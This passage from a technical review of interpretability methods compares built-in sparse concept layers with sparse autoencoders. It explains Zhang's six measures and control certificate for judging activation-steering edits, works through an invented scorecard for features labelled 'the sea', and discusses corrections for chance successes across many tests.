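3. It adds up the directions of the 48 active features, weighted by their activations, and rescales the sum to the length of the original vector.
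4. The MLP receives only this sum.

Step 2 reduces computation because the layer doesn't score the whole dictionary. The program also saves memory by calculating each direction from the feature's number instead of storing it. The calculation checks whether certain groups of binary digits contain an even or odd number of ones, hence the name. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the cosine between any two directions has an absolute value below 0.05, compared with 0.5 for *fog* and *bridge* in the earlier two-dimensional example.

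Unlike an SAE, the sparse layer has no error term to carry missing information into the MLP, so the MLP can act only on the active features. But the features don't have a linear path to the logits, because the MLP and later layers transform them. The attention heads also still read the full residual stream. Researchers have to label the features after training, and automatic labels were less accurate than for SAEs, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two SAE designs.

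Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer with an ordinary model of similar language ability that had an SAE added after training. They used the name task from Makelov and colleagues and two similar tasks, one on gendered pronouns and one on the years in which wars ended. They made the same kind of fitted edits to one, two or four features. On all three tasks, the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits to change the answer.

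Counting edits favours the ParityTransformer, however, because one of its edits can swap an active feature for a different one. The same swap takes two SAE edits, since each changes the activation of only one feature. The task about wars had only 17 to 23 usable sentence pairs. Fitted edits are also weak evidence about whether the features' labels are accurate.

Mack and colleagues also tested edits on free text, using 100 simple concepts, such as "religion" and "space", and 30 openings from news articles. They chose a set of features for each concept by comparing texts with and without it, and a judge rated the results. The highest average concept score was about 0.23 out of 2 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the ordinary model with an SAE. On the rubric, 0.5 means "very subtle hints", so neither model expressed the concepts well on average. The ParityTransformer lost less fluency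 than the ordinary model as the strength of the edits increased.

Mack and colleagues edited the ParityTransformer at many layers and the other model at only one, because each worked best that way. This is a fair way to compare the best available methods, but the difference in scores could come from the number of edited layers as well as from the architecture.

Sparse layers made training much less efficient. The large ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that an ordinary model reached with 3 billion, and each token took longer to process. Mack and colleagues estimate that training took 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as training an ordinary model with similar ability.

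### Comparing built-in concepts with SAEs

Of the three designs, only the ParityTransformer has been compared directly with SAEs, and that comparison doesn't test whether a label predicts an effect. Steerling's score of 0.963 isn't directly comparable with the 0.165 for SAE features in AxBench. Both scales run from 0 to 2, but AxBench's score also depends on whether the answer follows the instruction, and the models, concepts and prompts differ.

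A fairer test would compare two models trained on the same data, one with a concept module and the other with an SAE added after training. Researchers would choose concepts that both dictionaries cover, predict the size of each edit's effect, and run both edits on the same held-out prompts with the same judge. Madsen and colleagues already have matching pairs of small models from their scaling experiments, so part of the expensive training is done.

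## Combining the measures into one test

Testing an edit to a concept produces several results that may disagree, whether the concept comes from an SAE or from a layer built into the model. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports attention heads that passed tests of necessity, decoding and reversal but failed a test of transfer. Zhang's protocol therefore reports six measures separately. A certificate then combines target error, off-target change and edit size into one verdict.

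### Zhang's six measures

The protocol mostly uses pairs of prompts. The edit acts on the *source* prompt and is meant to produce the output that the *target* prompt already gives. For a multiple-choice question, the target is the original question, and the source is the same question with the correct option and a wrong one swapped. An edit pushes a few sites in the model, each with its own base strength. The *dose* $\gamma$ multiplies all these strengths, with $\gamma = 1$ for the planned edit.

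**Reaching the target.** The target error is the ratio introduced earlier, $\|q - F(\gamma)\| / \|q\|$, where $q$ represents the wanted changes and $F(\gamma)$ the achieved ones. If the wanted change is 2.0 and the edit achieves 1.5, the error is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. An edit that does nothing has an error of 1.

**Reversing with the opposite edit.** Applying the opposite edit to the target prompt should make its output resemble the source's. The score is a ratio of distances:

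$$R = \frac{\text{distance from the target's normal output}}{\text{distance from the source's normal output}}$$

Suppose the source normally scores 1 and the target 3. If the opposite edit lowers the target's score to 1.5, the new score is 1.5 away from the target's normal score and 0.5 away from the source's. $R$ is therefore 3, which passes because the test requires a ratio of at least 2.

**Dose response.** Progress towards the target at each dose is

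$$P(\gamma) = \frac{q \cdot F(\gamma)}{\|q\|^2}$$

which is 0.75 when the edit achieves 1.5 of a wanted 2.0. For some tasks, Zhang uses the change in the average output instead. The edit passes if dose and progress have a rank correlation of at least 0.95, which tests whether progress rises with the dose but not by how much.

**Adjustment by feedback.** A program measures the average output $M$, compares it with a requested value $m^*$ and changes the dose:

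$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma_t + \eta\,(m^* - M(\gamma_t))$$

With $\eta = 0.15$, a shortfall of 2 raises the dose by 0.3. The program makes up to 12 adjustments and scores a hit if the final error is within a tolerance. A hit shows that someone can tune the edit after seeing its effect, which is easier than predicting the effect.

**Preserving other behaviour.** On $n$ prompts outside the task, the measure averages the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities without the edit, $p$, and with it, $p'$:

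$$L_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, p'_j)$$

One way to reuse an edit on new prompts is to keep the chosen sites but refit their strengths using the correct outputs for those prompts. A stricter way is to freeze the whole edit, and only this way tests a prediction.

### The control certificate

An edit earns the certificate if it meets three limits at once:

$$\text{error} \le \varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{off}} \le \delta, \qquad E \le \kappa$$

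$E$ is the size of the edit, measured as the squared length of the push, summed over the edited sites and averaged over prompts. Zhang's reference limits are 0.4 for target error, 0.001 for off-target change and 2 for edit size. An edit with a target error of 0.25 and an off-target change of 0.0005 would still fail if its size were 3.

The certificate applies only to the prompts tested and does not cover reversal, dose response, feedback or reuse. Its size limit also depends on the scale of a model's activations, so for a feature edit, dividing $E$ by the squared length of the residual stream would make the limit easier to compare between models.

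### Results on four tasks

Zhang tested the protocol on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The tests covered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the sentiment of the next word, refusal, and the name task described earlier. In most tests, an algorithm chose up to eight attention heads by estimating how much a small push on each would help.

Each edit pushes a head's activation in some direction, and the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of algorithm. A *pair-specific* direction is the activation on the target prompt minus the activation on the source, so it uses information about the right output for that prompt. A *fixed* direction is the average of these differences over training pairs. An SAE feature also has one direction for all prompts, so the results for fixed directions are more relevant to sparse concepts.

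The table gives results on new prompts for one of the three algorithms, with eight runs per task. A dash means there was no comparable test.

| Measure | STEM questions: pair-specific | STEM questions: fixed | Sentiment: pair-specific | Sentiment: fixed | Refusal: pair-specific | Refusal: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average target error | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Runs with error of 0.4 or less | 8/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
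| Runs that passed reversal | 8/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| Runs with a rising dose response | 6/8 | 4/8 | – | – | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Feedback requests met | 47/48 | 7/48 | – | – | 21/40 | 21/40 |
| Runs that preserved other behaviour | 0/8 | – | – | 0/8 | – | 0/8 |

On STEM questions, the fixed directions did slightly worse than no edit. In four of the eight runs, a higher dose made the correct answer steadily less likely. A likely reason is that each pair's direction points towards a particular answer letter, so averaging the directions over questions with different correct letters leaves little that helps on a new question.

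Refusal had a perfect dose response in every run, yet the edit left about 80% of the wanted change undone. Its feedback score also overstates how well the edit worked, because the unedited model was within tolerance for 10 of the 21 requests counted as met. The requested values were 0.1 apart and the tolerance was 0.1, so an unedited model could meet two neighbouring requests.

In a separate analysis of the sentiment runs, fixed directions achieved 94% of the wanted change in the average score, although the target error was 0.75. Errors on individual prompts can cancel out in the average. If the wanted change were 2 on each of two prompts and the edit achieved 4 on one and 0 on the other, the average change would be exactly right, but the target error would be 1, the same as for no edit.

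Results on the name task looked good on every measure that used the same sentences for fitting and testing. One algorithm had an average error of 0.20, passed reversal in all ten runs and met all 24 feedback requests. When the same heads and strengths were used on new sentences, with directions specific to each pair, the result was off by more than 30% of its correct value for about two thirds of the pairs.

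How well an edit could be reused on multiple-choice questions depended on which parts of it were frozen. A separate experiment edited the outputs of whole model components. On humanities questions, the edit recovered 99% of the wanted change when its strengths were refitted, but only 2% when it was fully frozen. Refitted edits at randomly chosen sites recovered 76%, so a good score after refitting is weak evidence that the sites are special.

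Almost every edit failed on preservation, but the limit of 0.001 nats is strict. The sentiment edit in the table changed the probabilities by 0.011 nats on average, equivalent to a rise of about 1% in perplexity on text from the unedited model. For the multiple-choice edits, part of the measured change may also be the intended effect, because the off-target prompts were MMLU questions and these edits aim to change answers to such questions.

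Very weak edits do well on preservation. Editing a single refusal head changed off-target probabilities by less than a millionth of a nat, but it met no feedback requests beyond those the unedited model already met. Wherever Zhang measured both target error and preservation on new prompts, no set of runs passed both. The fitting procedure for multiple choice and refusal did not limit edit size or off-target change, and Zhang does not claim the full certificate for these edits.

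### How far these results apply to sparse concepts

The framework allows edits to SAE features, but these experiments edited attention heads and other components that were chosen for their effect and had no labels. The experiments therefore test whether the measures can distinguish between edits, and provide no evidence that a concept's name predicts its effect.

The measured outputs are also far from finished text. The name and multiple-choice tasks use logits, and the sentiment and refusal scores compare the probabilities of two short word lists at one position. The refusal list includes "I" and "Can", which can also begin a helpful answer. Zhang generated 320 continuations of harmful requests, but each was only 16 tokens long and ended while the model was still reasoning, so they don't show whether the model would have refused.

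### Applying the measures to written text

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies the measures to properties of finished output, such as the length or formality of a text. It treats the model as a black box and separates three properties. An output is *reachable* from a given prompt if some setting of the control produces it. The model is *controllable* over a range of outputs if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt, and *calibrated* if the output follows the setting. In experiments that mainly used prompting, control was fragile and depended heavily on the task and model.

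Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many outputs it takes to find what is reachable. Divide the possible scores into $N$ ranges, and ignore any range with a probability below $p$. To find all the others with a confidence of $1 - \delta$, one needs

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

independent outputs. With ten ranges, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 104 outputs from one starting prompt. A researcher could generate them at randomly chosen strengths. If none had a formality score between 0.8 and 0.9, that range would be either out of reach or rare under this way of choosing strengths.

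Target error has to be adapted for text because it compares results prompt by prompt. Suppose an edit raises the true chance of a sea story from 10% to exactly the requested 60% on every prompt. If the researcher estimates each prompt's chance from ten stories, sampling noise alone gives a target error of about 0.3. It is better to compute the error for groups of prompts, with a few hundred stories per group.

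To test reversal, the researcher needs prompts that normally produce the behaviour. The researcher must also check that the opposite edit leaves the text coherent, because an edit that jumbles the text could also stop it from mentioning the sea. Feedback also needs prompts separate from the test prompts. *State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) enforces this separation with a locking rule that allows only one evaluation of the chosen intervention on the test data.

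### A worked scorecard

Two methods can have nearly equal concept scores on English requests and still differ greatly in relevance and in their results in other languages. On English requests to Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues found that low-rank finetuning raised the concept rating by 1.08 points out of 2 and an editing method called FLAS raised it by 1.06. However, FLAS reduced the responses' relevance to the request by more than twice as much. On requests in four other languages, the concept rating rose by 1.12 with finetuning and 0.47 with FLAS.

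In this invented example, a dictionary has two features labelled "the sea", and a researcher wants to know whether the label predicts what each one does. Edit A clamps the first feature and edit B clamps the second, at strengths chosen on separate prompts. The researcher writes down the thresholds in the table before the test. All the test prompts are new, and the figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

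| Measure | Threshold | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea stories on 200 story requests, 10% without an edit | Interval within 50–70% | 61% (54–67%), pass | 61% (54–67%), pass |
| Sea stories after the opposite edit on 200 requests about voyages, 80% without an edit | Interval below 33% | 25% (20–31%), pass | 74% (68–80%), fail |
| Rank correlation between strength and share of sea stories | At least 0.95 | 1.0, pass | 1.0, pass |
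| Requested shares of 25%, 40% and 55% reached by feedback | All three, within 8 points | 3 of 3, pass | 1 of 3, fail |
| Loss of accuracy on 1,000 arithmetic questions | Interval below 5 points | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4), pass | 9.0 (6.8 to 11.2), fail |
| Stories with heavy repetition | Interval below 5% | 1.0% (0.3–3.6%), pass | 1.5% (0.5–4.3%), pass |
| Size of the push relative to the residual stream | At most 10% | 8%, pass | 8%, pass |
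| Mentions of the sea in 200 letters and speeches | Interval above 40% | 52% (45–59%), pass | 18% (13–24%), fail |

The 33% limit for the opposite edit comes from Zhang's ratio. A share of 33% is about 47 points below the normal 80% and 23 points above the 10% for ordinary requests, so the ratio is about 2. Edit B's 74% gives a ratio of 0.09.

The dose response doesn't distinguish the two edits. As the strength rises, edit A produces shares of 10%, 24%, 43% and 61%, and edit B produces 10%, 12%, 14% and 61%. Both sequences rise at every step, so both have a rank correlation of 1 with strength, although edit B has little effect until the last step. The feedback test detects this difference, because a small change in strength makes edit B overshoot the lower requests.

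Suppose the researcher also decided beforehand to require every measure except feedback, because the label doesn't cover fine-tuning. Edit A then passes. The researcher can report that it raised mentions of the sea in stories, letters and speeches, as predicted, and kept the measured damage within the limits. Edit B fails three required measures. Its result supports a narrower claim, that the edit at this strength produces sea stories on ordinary story requests but makes the model substantially worse at arithmetic.

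Edit A's result is evidence only about how well the edit controls the writing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a direction can control behaviour without being the variable the model itself uses for the concept. Showing that the model uses the direction this way would require further evidence, such as how the edit combines with the rest of the model's computation.

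Testers must set the thresholds before seeing the results because small changes to them can reverse a verdict. When Zhang relaxed the feedback tolerance for refusal from 0.1 to 0.2, the edit in the table met 37 of 40 requests instead of 21. The report should also include the failures. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) recommends a profile that records where control works, where it fails and how much it affects harmless behaviour.

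### When to average and when to set a minimum

Suppose the researcher instead gave each edit one point for each check it passed. Edit B would score four out of eight. An edit of size zero would score three, because it leaves arithmetic intact, causes no repetition and is the smallest possible edit. If the researcher added ten more checks for harm, the zero edit would pass them all and score 13 out of 18, or 72%, even though it produces no extra sea stories.

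An average across prompts can mislead in the same way. On the STEM edits, two of Zhang's algorithms changed the off-target probabilities by an average of 0.58 and 0.13 nats, but the median changes were 0.05 and 0.06. A few badly disrupted prompts account for most of the difference between the averages and the medians.

It is better to require a minimum score on every measure when the claim depends on each of them. For example, if an edit was predicted to leave the model's arithmetic intact, more stories about the sea can't make up for worse arithmetic. AxBench's harmonic mean partly meets this requirement because a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, but a high rating can still offset a low one that is above zero.

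If an edit must reach a minimum score on every measure, a good edit can fail by chance. An edit with a 90% chance of passing each of seven required measures passes all seven only 48% of the time, if the results are independent. Testers can reduce this risk by using more prompts per measure and requiring only the measures needed to support the claim.

Averages suit several noisy measurements of the same thing, such as three judges' ratings of one story. They can also help to compare methods if the ranking doesn't depend on the weights. Yang and colleagues tested this with a million random weightings of their eleven side-effect measures, checking whether any method beat their main prompting method on both concept rating and weighted side effects. When all weightings were equally likely, no method beat it on both in at least 99.8% of cases. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, at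 least one method did in 11% of cases for the smaller Gemma model and 8% for the larger.

That makes their overall comparison fairly robust, but the measures aren't interchangeable. When Yang and colleagues also ranked the methods on each measure separately, the rankings differed. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others, so a method that looks safe on average may be a poor choice for someone who cares mainly about needless refusals.

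A test can also hold one measure fixed and compare methods on the other. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts the strength of each method until the text has a coherence score of 80, then compares how strongly the wanted trait appears. This avoids having to decide how much coherence to give up for a stronger trait, but the ranking could differ at another level of coherence.

### Chance successes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports that some activations in a language model with random weights similarly appeared to track the sentiment of film reviews.

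With six measures, the risk of a false success depends on how the researcher combines them. Suppose a useless edit has a 5% chance of passing each measure, independently of the others. If one pass is enough to call the edit a success, the chance of a false success is 26%. If the edit has to pass all six, the chance is far below 5%, so a researcher who requires a minimum on every measure does not need to correct for the number of measures.

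Testing many features requires a correction because chance successes add up, as in the earlier search through 100 features. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, so with 20 features, each would have to meet a rate of 0.25% instead of 5%. Random-direction controls would then take much more compute, because each feature would need 399 random directions instead of 19.

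The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and suits a search for several promising features. It starts from each feature's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the feature had no effect. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The features up to that rank count as findings. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of findings that are false at 5% or less. With 20 features, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.025, ten times the Bonferroni limit.

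Zhang does not apply a single correction for multiple comparisons across the six measures. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest contrasts, such as eight passes out of eight with pair-specific directions and none with fixed ones. It could more plausibly explain small differences between the algorithms, such as five passes against six, because eight runs are too few to distinguish them reliably.
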